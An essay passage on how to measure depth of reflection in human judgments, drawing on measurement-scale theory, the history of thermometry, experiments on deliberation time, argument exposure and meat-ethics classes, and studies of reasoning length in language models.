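Ordinal and interval scales differ in how far their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing function, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 50, 51. The only changes an interval scale allows are those of the form *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the resulting standard rule that a conclusion is valid only if it stays true under every change the scale allows.

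Averages of ordinal numbers often break this rule. In Larroulet Philippi's example, one group of minerals has hardness 2, 3 and 4, and another has 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. Replacing each number *x* with 2 to the power *x* keeps the order, but the averages become 9.3 and 8. If these were the depths of judgments in two training sets, whether the sets had the same average depth would depend on the numbers chosen as labels, but their median depths would still be equal after the replacement.

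Renaming the levels also leaves the basic design of an extrapolation test unchanged, as long as their order is kept. If researchers train on levels 1 to 3 and test on levels 4 and 5, they can rename the five levels 1, 10, 11, 500 and 501, and each set will contain the same judgments. A finding that error is higher at the fifth level than at the fourth will also still hold. But a claim that error grows in proportion to depth can become false when the levels are renamed, as some invented results show.

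| Minutes of thought | Doublings since one minute | Predictor's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 30% |

The error rises by 3.3 points per minute between 1 and 4 minutes but by only 0.8 between 4 and 16, so its curve flattens when plotted against minutes. When plotted against the logarithm of minutes, the same points lie on a straight line that rises 5 points with every doubling. Error therefore grows linearly with depth if depth is measured in log minutes, but its growth slows if depth is measured in minutes. Both axes put the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

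The choice of plot matters most when extrapolating beyond the data. Extending the straight line on the logarithmic plot gives an error of 40% at 64 minutes, while extending the last segment of the other plot gives 70%. The researchers can still report that error rose 5 points per doubling of *minutes*, because minutes have real units, but they can't report a rate per unit of depth.

The gap from level 1 to level 4 is larger than the gap from level 1 to level 3 because the first contains the second, but the order does not determine whether the gap from 1 to 2 is larger than the gap from 3 to 4. Kordi and colleagues report that transfer weakens with distance. The ordinal part of this finding is that a model trained on one bin generally does worse the further the test bin is from it in a given direction. This does not imply that two jumps of three bins at different places on the scale cover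 the same distance in difficulty.

Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement", partly because they cannot support rates of change. An ordinal scale of depth therefore can't support a law of how error grows with depth, but dividing judgments into a training set and a test set doesn't require one. Other critics think Stevens's rules for analyzing data from each type of scale are too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories as a guide to data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and advised caution rather than a ban.

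Larroulet Philippi argues that most real scales lie between ordinal and interval, because researchers usually know something about the size of the steps. If error in the invented results rises in a straight line with depth, and no step between neighbouring levels is three or more times as large as any other, the next step would add between 3.3 and 30 points, giving an error between about 33% and 60%. If the researchers knew only the order of the levels and that error keeps rising, they could predict only an error above 30%. Friedrich Mohs, who devised the mineral scale, had a sense of how large its steps were, and later measurements largely confirmed it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about steps in reflection, so for now it is safer to treat depth as ordinal.

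### The precedent of temperature

All this may seem too much to ask of a new field, since people measured temperature for well over a century before they had a theory of it, and their first scales were crude. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, lists seventeenth-century reference points such as the greatest summer heat, deep cellars and melting butter. Early instruments were thermoscopes, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, dates the distinction between thermoscopes and true thermometers to Joseph Black's work around 1760, and argues that this history is a better guide to measuring mental attributes than formal measurement theory.

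Early thermometry had difficulties similar to those of measuring reflection. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all agree at 0° and 100°, yet when the mercury reads 50°, the alcohol reads 44° and the water 26°. At the points listed in the NYU notes, the three thermometers put temperatures in the same order but differ on the intervals between them. Researchers would already need a correct thermometer to find out which liquid expands evenly. Similarly, they would need to know how deep judgments are before they could check directly whether the number of minutes or arguments tracks depth.

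In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of one kind still agreed with each other when he varied their construction. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them correct.

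Other corrections came from controlling the reference points and comparing independent methods. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling. Experimenters learned to use steam at a standard pressure as the reference point instead of boiling water. Later, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical instrument, and got about −40°C with each. Instruments could even correct the sensations that had first made people trust them. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows that it is the same temperature throughout.

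A rough scale is therefore a reasonable start if researchers can find out where it is wrong. Minutes of thought could serve as the early thermometer, and the equivalent of Regnault's comparison would be to test whether different routes to the same level give the same result. Regnault could reheat his apparatus and put two thermometers in one bath, but Nora can't forget the arguments she has read and meet them again in another order, so researchers have to compare groups of people and accept the extra noise. Regnault also assumed that a bath has only one temperature. If depth has several dimensions, minutes and argument counts could each give consistent results across routes and still disagree with each other, without either being faulty.

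Extending a scale is harder still. Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but according to the NYU notes, each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was possible because people could measure existing kilns in several ways. For reflection that nobody has done yet, researchers could only compare predictions with each other.

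## Deliberation time

Time is the obvious measure of how much reflection went into a judgment. Measuring it costs almost nothing, and researchers who need deeper judgments can pay people to think for longer. Time automatically meets the first two conditions for a scale, comparison and transitivity. It is unclear whether judgments change in any regular way as people take longer, and whether people spend the extra time reflecting. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments relevant to these questions, nearly all with times between a few seconds and a few minutes.

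### An early attempt to predict slow judgments

The closest experiment to an extrapolation test over deliberation time was reported in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), when language models were far weaker than they are now. The team wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict slow judgments from many fast ones and a smaller number of slow ones. If someone needs five hours to check the facts in a video lecture, collecting millions of such checks is impractical. The same person's impression after 30 seconds is much easier to collect, and it carries some information about what they would conclude after five hours.

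Participants did two tasks. In the estimation task, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability. For each estimation question, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, then 60 more seconds to revise it, then another 180. For political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Each person therefore judged the same question at three depths, so the effect of depth can be separated from the difficulty of the question.

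The algorithms had to predict the slow judgments in a test set and were scored by their average squared error. If someone's slow judgment was 90% and the algorithm predicted 60%, the squared error was 0.3², or 0.09. To imitate a project with few slow judgments, the team hid most of them from the training data. In the most extreme case, about 3% of the training examples kept their slow judgment.

| | Estimation | Political statements |
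|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Error when always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best error, all slow judgments in training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best error, about 3% of them in training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Error when predicting the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best result, 0.098, corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%. The gain was much smaller for political statements. Predicting people's judgments is different from predicting the truth, as the last row of the table shows. An algorithm that always predicted complete certainty in the right answer did worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong.

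Evans and colleagues said their data had turned out badly, mainly because fast and slow judgments were too alike. Slow answers were significantly more accurate, but by less than they had hoped. People who felt confident after 15 seconds rarely changed their judgments. Participants could also stop early, so a "slow" judgment on a very easy or very hard question might have taken 30 seconds or less.

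The team had also expected algorithms to learn differences between people, such as who was better at science questions and who was better at sport, but half the participants answered five questions or fewer. When the team ranked people on one half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, it could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. With all the slow judgments available, the algorithm that did best on estimation ignored who was answering and what the question said, and fitted a trend over time to everyone's answers to each question. The algorithms could not learn much from the wording either, because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions.

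For later experiments, the team suggested tasks that need more research and where a little extra work gives a slightly better answer, as well as questions that are not about objective facts. They tried one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

Even with better data, this would not have tested extrapolation, because the training set always contained some slow judgments. Three per cent of the slow estimation judgments is fewer than 200, but those are still examples of what the algorithm had to predict. The same questions could also appear in training and test, so the training data sometimes included other people's slow answers to a test question. In another way, the test was harder than necessary, because the team removed the person's medium judgment of each test question from the training data, and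 four times out of five the fast one too. The algorithm therefore usually lacked the quick answer it might have built on. The data are still in the project's public repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so anyone could train on the first two answers alone and score only on the third, although fast and slow answers are so similar that there would be little to predict.

### Forty seconds with a philosophical case

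Estimation questions have right answers, and more time plausibly brings people closer to them. Kneer and colleagues tested whether reflection changes judgments of philosophical cases, on the thin conception of reflection as focused mental effort. They chose four cases on which most philosophers agree and the public does not:

- Wanda reads the correct time off a station clock that has been broken for days. Does she know what time it is?
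- Kate has studied for a history exam, goes blank, and writes down the right year without much conviction. Does she know it? Does she believe it?
- The head of a film studio adopts a policy for profit and doesn't care that it will make the films better, or in another version worse. Did the studio head know it would?
- John learned at school that a man called Gödel proved a theorem, but Gödel's friend Schmidt really proved it. Whom does John mean by "Gödel"?

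Some participants answered under no special conditions. Others had to wait before answering, expected double pay for a "right" answer, knew they would have to explain their reasons, or first solved a small math puzzle meant to put them in an analytic frame of mind. The experimenters made each delay about twice as long as a leisurely reading would take.

| Experiment | People | Forced delay |
|---|---|---|
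| Broken clock | 179 | 40 seconds |
| Broken clock, repeated | 264 | None |
| Exam answer | 385 | 60 seconds |
| Film studio | 701 | 40 seconds |
| Gödel | 274 | 60 seconds |

The delay had no detectable effect on answers to any of the four cases. Of 18 comparisons between a treated group and its control group, only two showed any sign of an effect, both in the repeat of the clock experiment. Payment clearly shifted answers there, and having to give reasons seemed to as well, though not significantly on its own. Both shifts were away from the philosophers' view, whereas the same two treatments had seemed to move people towards it in the original run. Kneer and colleagues suspect the shifts were due to chance. They also found that, among people who were not made to wait, those who took longer did not answer differently.

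The experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but not small ones. The delay group in the first experiment had only 38 people. If reading took half of a 40-second delay, participants had only about 20 seconds left to think. So the results are good evidence that waiting half a minute has little effect on these judgments, but weak evidence about what an afternoon of reflection would do. A researcher who wants levels of depth could not use immediate answers and answers given after 40 seconds as two levels here, because there would be little change to predict.

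Deliberation can change the concerns behind people's answers even when the overall answer stays the same. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three experiments in which people thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas. Their overall preference between saving more people and obeying a rule against harm did not change. But concern for moral norms rose in all three experiments when the researchers used a model that separates it from concern for consequences and a general reluctance to act. The treatment was thinking about reasons, though, not simply having more time.

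### Time pressure and moral dilemmas

Psychologists have studied deliberation time most intensively in moral judgment, because a well-known theory predicts its effect there. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that quick, emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, which rest on rights and duties, while slower reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones, which weigh harms against benefits. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger into its path. Most people say that pushing is wrong. If Greene is right, fewer people should say so when they have time to think.

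A 2012 experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene best fits the idea that deliberation time measures depth of reflection. Participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to reflect. This is the expected result if time measures reflection, since people who are reflecting should be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani* gives the sample as 142 people from a Harvard study pool.

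*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students, neither of which reproduced the original result. Participants had either no time to reflect or two minutes. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument worked slightly better than the weak one, but its advantage was the same with and without the two minutes.

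Earlier studies of time pressure also found an effect that a later, larger study did not. In experiments with 67 and 80 people, Suter and Hertwig found that people who answered quickly gave more deontological answers to dilemmas like the footbridge. Cummins and Cummins found the same pattern with 508 people. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, then tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. Across the four dilemmas, 48.6% of answers under time pressure were utilitarian, compared with 45.3% after a delay, a difference that could be due to chance.

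The individual dilemmas varied more. Approval of throwing a dying passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat was 46% under time pressure and 51% after the delay. Approval of pushing the stranger off the footbridge was 25% under time pressure and only 15% after the delay, the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo also found more utilitarian answers under time pressure, in four studies. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of teaching notes, describes two experiments by Vega and colleagues. Faster answers were more deontological in the first, but the pattern was reversed in the second, even though one of its aims was to replicate the first.

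Rehren (2024), *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies encouraged or hindered careful thought with time limits, delays, instructions, distracting memory tasks or fatigue. The pooled effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts, which was not statistically significant. If answers were evenly split, that would be a shift of about 3 percentage points. Small studies with results against the theory were suspiciously rare, and correcting for those that probably went unpublished reduced the estimate to about zero. Time limits and delays alone had no reliable effect. Studies that confirmed their treatment had worked did show a small effect of 0.11, which is some evidence for the theory.

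Rehren used these averages to test whether careful thinking pushes people towards utilitarian answers. A scale of depth only needs judgments to shift in some regular way, and the direction could differ between dilemmas. About 81% of the variation in Rehren's data was between results from the same study, which is consistent with such differences. If delay reliably lowered approval in the footbridge case and raised it in the lifeboat case, a predictor could learn both shifts. But for dilemmas of this kind, Suter and Hertwig found the opposite effect to the one Tinghög and colleagues found for the footbridge case, so nobody yet has a list of questions on which a minute's thought is known to move opinion in a consistent direction.

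Most of these results compare groups of people, and a group's average could stay the same while many of its members changed their minds in opposite directions. Bago and De Neys followed individuals instead. They asked people to judge a dilemma under time pressure while a second task occupied their attention, then to judge it again at their own pace. This two-response design is close to what an extrapolation test needs. As the teaching notes report, people rarely corrected themselves, and the vast majority of those who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had already given it the first time.

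A predictor could therefore do well in such an experiment by repeating the first answer. Some of that stability may come from the design, since people who have just given an answer may want to stay consistent with it. Evans and colleagues' participants, who revised their own earlier estimates, may have felt the same pressure. A researcher could avoid this by giving different people different amounts of time, but then could not tell who changed their answer.

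De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, also argues against the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition. An experimenter who finds that a slow judgment differs from a fast one has shown that time makes a difference, but still has to show that the slow judgment is better. Evans and colleagues could check the judgments in their tasks against the facts, but there is nothing to check against in the footbridge dilemma.

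### Why a slow answer may not be a deep one

The simplest scale based on time would sort answers by how long each person takes, but that time excludes any thinking done before the researcher asks the question. Nora, who loves bacon and feels uneasy about pigs, might take 40 seconds to say whether eating meat is wrong, while a friend who thought about it for two years before becoming a vegetarian answers in one second.

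Nora's 40 seconds might not contain much reflection either. People take longer when they are drawn about equally to two options, so a long response time can simply mean that someone is torn. Tinghög and colleagues cite work by Krajbich and others showing that response times often reflect such conflict. Conflict explains why utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma are slower than deontological ones, an old finding that seemed to support Greene. Utilitarian answers are rarer, and people who give an unusual answer tend to be more conflicted. When Baron and colleagues looked at dilemmas on which people were equally likely to answer either way, the difference in speed disappeared.

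People also decide when to stop deliberating. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* proposes that they usually deliberate only when their first answer doesn't feel right enough, whatever that answer is. Judgments with long response times would then come mostly from people who were unsure from the start. Training a model on quick answers and testing it on slow ones would therefore also mean moving from confident people to unsure ones, and that shift could cause the model's errors. Some people are also more reflective in general. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that any differences between reflective and intuitive people may be present from the start of a judgment, before extra time could have any effect.

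Assigning times at random removes most of these problems, because each group has about the same mix of torn, confident and reflective people. But it can't make participants think, and someone who has to wait 60 seconds for a button to appear may spend 50 of them looking out of the window. Suppose a minute of real thought would raise approval of a policy from 50% to 70%, but only a quarter of participants use the minute to think. Approval in the whole group would rise by just 5 points, to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group.

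Rehren notes that time pressure may often reduce comprehension, so some people given very little time may misread the question they are answering. An extrapolation test that used their answers as its shallow level would partly measure improved comprehension rather than deeper reflection.

Over longer periods, opinions can drift without reflection. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their ratings between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change them again by the third, which would be unexpected if they had settled the matter by thinking it through. Only a small part of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds through further thought or discussion. If researchers asked Nora today and again in a month, and called the second answer deeper, much of the difference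 could be noise. Asking a third time would help show whether the change had lasted.

People can also do quite different things in the same amount of time. Four minutes on one of Evans and colleagues' estimation questions meant mental arithmetic, while four minutes on a political statement could mean reading news reports. The arithmetic reorganizes what a person already knew, whereas the reading teaches them something new. There is no obvious reason to count the two as equally deep, or to count either as equal to four minutes of talking with a friend who disagrees.

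### Thinking budgets in language models

Language models allow a cleaner version of the experiment. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can turn this on or off or limit its length. Researchers can then measure the reasoning by counting its tokens, or word fragments. A model can also answer the same question twice with no memory of its first answer, which Nora cannot do. The results show how well the length of reasoning works as a measure when researchers can record it exactly, but not how people's judgments change with time.

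Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or at its minimum, then at a light setting. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarian or deontological.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
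|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed, and some of the changes may be noise, since even within a single mode a model's three answers to the same scenario disagreed for up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The extra reasoning changed the framework a model gave as its justification more often than it changed the verdict. Under "light reasoning", one model used 80 times as many tokens as another. The two models that wrote the most also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed far fewer.

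Reasoning may have helped on the hard cases. On 21 scenarios where the models disagreed at first, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it, although Madur warns that this result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. On four of the other 79 scenarios, reasoning broke a unanimous verdict. With reasoning, three models were also more consistent when details such as a person's race or nationality changed. Each improved on only one or two of ten sets of scenarios, so this is weak evidence that reasoning can improve the quality of a judgment without changing most verdicts.

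*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning in steps and measured bias, which is closer to a measure of quality. Each of 30 business decisions came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it (anchoring). The bias score was the difference between a model's answers to the two versions. If longer reasoning works like careful reflection, the score should shrink as the reasoning grows.

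Anchoring did not reliably shrink with longer reasoning for any model, and it was as strong at the greatest length as with no reasoning. But the experiment covered a narrower range than planned, because the models did not closely follow the limits Kraishan set. When the limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, its average use rose only from 437 to 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 overran the 1,024-token limit in 79% of its answers. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model actually used, and concluded that the requested budget is a poor measure of how much a model reasons. Experiments with people have the same weakness, since they usually record the time allowed, and participants may finish thinking long before it runs out.

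Forcing a model to keep reasoning can make its answers less accurate. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, stopped small open models from ending their reasoning on mathematics problems by inserting the word "Wait" each time they tried. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length increased from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Larger and newer models may handle forced reasoning better, but this result is a concern for any scale built on length, because ranking those answers by tokens would have put the least accurate ones at the top.

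Both teams found that changing what the model did helped more than having it reason for longer. Ghosal and colleagues divided a budget of 16,000 tokens among several separate attempts, took the most common answer, and got accuracy up to 22% higher than with one long attempt. Kraishan added one line telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested it, which no increase in reasoning had done, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction just missed statistical significance. If this holds for people, two groups that think for equally long could reach different depths of reflection because of what they were asked to think about.

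## Exposure to information and arguments

Researchers could record what Nora has read and heard instead of timing her. On this measure, a judgment is deeper if the person making it has considered more of the relevant facts and arguments. This is close to what Rawls asked of a wide equilibrium. It is also convenient for experimenters, because giving people an essay is easier than making them think. But two collections of arguments often can't be compared the way two lengths of time can.

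### How many judgments can be ranked

We can treat each judgment as the set of arguments its holder has considered. One judgment is then deeper than another if its set includes all of the other's arguments and at least one more. This rule assumes only that considering another argument adds depth, so nobody has to decide which arguments are good. It ranks Nora above the friend who has considered only animal suffering. It can't rank her against her brother, because his second argument was about farmers' livelihoods and hers was about climate change.

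With three arguments there are eight possible sets, from none to all three, and 28 pairs of sets. The rule can rank a pair only if one set contains the other. In that case, each argument is in both sets, in the larger one only, or in neither, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The two sets are identical in eight of these, so the rule can rank 19 of the 28 pairs. For *n* arguments, it can rank 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs.

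| Arguments | Possible sets | Pairs of sets | Pairs the rule can rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 211 | 43% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | about 3.5 billion | 0.6% |

After the first few arguments, each new one reduces the share by about a quarter. Ten arguments is not many for a question like meat-eating, and Nora worked through twelve in her month of evenings.

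The table assumes that every set is equally likely, which is too pessimistic. If nearly everyone hears about suffering first, climate second and livelihoods third, most people's sets will be nested inside one another. Experimenters can also create nested sets by giving one group the first argument, another group the first two, and so on. Ten arguments then produce a chain of eleven levels with no incomparable pairs. But there are 252 ways to choose five arguments out of ten, so "level five" in one laboratory could be a different set from "level five" in another. The rule also doesn't account for the order in which people received the arguments.

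### Counting and weighting

Counting the arguments each person has considered makes any two people comparable. Nora and her brother have each considered two, so they are at the same level. But a count treats a central argument and a trivial one as equal, and Nora could gain a level by reading the argument about suffering again in different words.

A natural fix is to give each argument a positive weight and add up the weights. This always agrees with the inclusion rule where that rule gives an answer, because adding an argument always raises the total. Where the rule gives no answer, the order depends on the weights. For example, whether Nora ranks above or below her brother depends on whether climate change has more weight than livelihoods. With ten arguments, the order of 89% of pairs depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

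A panel of philosophers could set the weights, but a philosopher who thinks animals have no moral standing would give suffering a weight near zero, and the panel would have to settle part of the dispute before the experiment began. Researchers could instead weight arguments by how many minds they change. This is measurable, but it gives a misleading advertisement a high weight if it persuades many people. It also guarantees that the higher levels contain more persuasive material, so a shift in opinion between levels would be no evidence that the scale tracks reflection. Letting people weight the arguments for themselves avoids both problems, but the scores then mean something different for each person.

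### Reasons for and against a first choice

People who read an argument may not take it seriously. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. Most kept their first choice whichever reasons they saw. Opposing reasons changed more minds than supporting ones, but the effect was small, and the first choice predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side more favourably.

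Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, found larger effects on one dilemma. They used the footbridge case and the switch case, in which someone can save five people by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger. In each of two experiments, about 800 people rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Some first read eight arguments and ticked the ones they were taking into account.

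| Arguments read | Switch: change from control group | Footbridge: change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – |
| Eight for the usual verdict | None detected | None detected |
| Eight against it | Less approval in both experiments | More approval in one of the two |
| Four for, four against | Less approval in both experiments | None detected |

The shifts in the switch case were at least a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. A count of arguments would put all three reading groups at level eight, but those who read eight supporting arguments answered like people who had read none, and clearly differently from the other two reading groups. The inclusion rule does better, but only because it makes fewer comparisons. It puts the control group below the three reading groups and doesn't rank those three against each other.

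Corral and Rutchick suspect that supporting arguments had no effect because people had already thought of them. If so, participants who read eight of them may have encountered hardly any new ones. Participants also didn't take in everything they were shown. Those who read four arguments on each side ticked fewer than four in total, on average, and more of the ticked arguments supported the usual verdict than opposed it. Experimenters can record what they give people to read, but depth on this measure depends on what people have considered, including arguments they had thought of before the experiment.

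Two further experiments, with about 1,000 people each, distinguished the effect of arguments from the effect of time. Waiting two minutes before answering had no detectable effect on either dilemma. Reading nine opposing arguments reduced approval in the switch case, and waiting two minutes after reading them reduced it further, from an average rating of 4.4 to 3.9 in one experiment and from 4.3 to 3.7 in the other. Waiting before reading had no further effect. Time may therefore matter mainly when people have something unfamiliar to think about, which would help explain why delays alone have had so little effect. Approval in the footbridge case did not change reliably in three of the four experiments.

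### Classes on the ethics of meat

The best evidence that arguments can change opinions outside a laboratory concerns Nora's question. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned about half the discussion groups in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside to study the ethics of eating meat, and the rest to study charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film advocating vegetarianism.

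About a week later, 43% of participants in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations on the full answer scale. Receipts from campus restaurants also showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) taught the material to 730 students and asked for their opinions before and after. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, or 0.43 standard deviations. This time, half the discussion groups watched the film in class, which created three nested levels: no teaching, the article and discussion, and the article, discussion and film. Agreement rose from 37% to 56% without the film and from 35% to 51% with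 it, so the article and discussion moved opinion a good deal and adding the film had no detectable effect. The study had no untaught group to compare opinions with, but the rise was similar to the 14-point difference in the first study.

These shifts are much larger than those a minute's delay has produced, so there is better evidence that exposure changes judgments systematically than that time does. But the same level of exposure may not mean the same thing for everyone. In the first study, agreement ranged from 27% among one teaching assistant's students to 59% among another's, although all had been assigned the same article. In the second, the overall differences between assistants could have been due to chance, but students whose assistant disclosed being vegetarian were more critical of meat than those whose assistant disclosed not being vegetarian. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it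 is unclear how much of the change came from argument, emotion or social influence. A scale that records only the reading would assign all these students the same depth.

Reading an argument did not always bring people closer to its conclusion, either. After reading Peter Singer's case against spending on luxuries, the charity groups were a quarter of a standard deviation less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid such spending. They may have resented the challenge, or realized how much they would have to give up.

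The effects of arguments can also fade, even though the number of arguments someone has encountered never goes down. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on climate and health. The meat share of those students' campus meals fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly where it started by the end of the year. The students had still encountered the arguments, but if they had forgotten those arguments, it would be odd to call their later choices more reflective.

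A more serious problem for an extrapolation test is that the researchers who choose the arguments also influence the reference judgments. In both Riverside studies, the assigned reading argued against eating meat, and students heard the other side only in discussion. If the course had assigned a defence of livestock farming instead, students would have read just as much and might well have moved the other way.

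### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists already predict what people would think if they knew more. They call the result "enlightened" or "fully informed" preferences, and Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens did much of the early work. Althaus, as quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, wanted to predict the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the consequences of each choice.

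The method needs only a survey. It asks people for their opinions, their personal characteristics and the answers to a factual quiz, which Econlib (2008) likens to a test of "Political IQ". Researchers then fit an equation for the chance that a person supports some policy. With one personal characteristic, it could be:

P(support) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *bk* + *cx* + *dkx*

Here *k* is the person's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and *x* is the characteristic, for example 1 if the person lives in a farming area and 0 if not. Researchers estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the survey data. The last term allows knowledge to affect groups differently. Econlib gives the example that knowledge might make rich people more favourable to markets and poor people more favourable to government. To predict someone's enlightened preference, researchers set *k* to 1 and keep *x* unchanged.

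Suppose a survey about banning factory farms gives *z* = −1 + 1.6*k* − 0.4*x* − 0.8*kx*. Nora lives in a city and gets half the quiz right, so *z* is −0.2 and her chance of supporting the ban is 45%. At full knowledge, *z* becomes 0.6 and her chance rises to 65%. Her brother has the same score but lives among farms, and his chance rises from 27% to 35%. If the population were half Noras and half brothers, support would rise from 36% to 50%. The brother is still much less likely than Nora to support the ban at full knowledge, so the method doesn't give everyone the opinions of the best informed.

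Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey with six knowledge questions. Of those surveyed, 49.4% supported remaining, compared with an estimated 54.5% if everyone had been fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus found public opinion as a whole changed by an average of 6.5 percentage points on American policy questions. Bartels found that incumbent presidents or their parties did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, though the winner would have been the same in all six elections studied.

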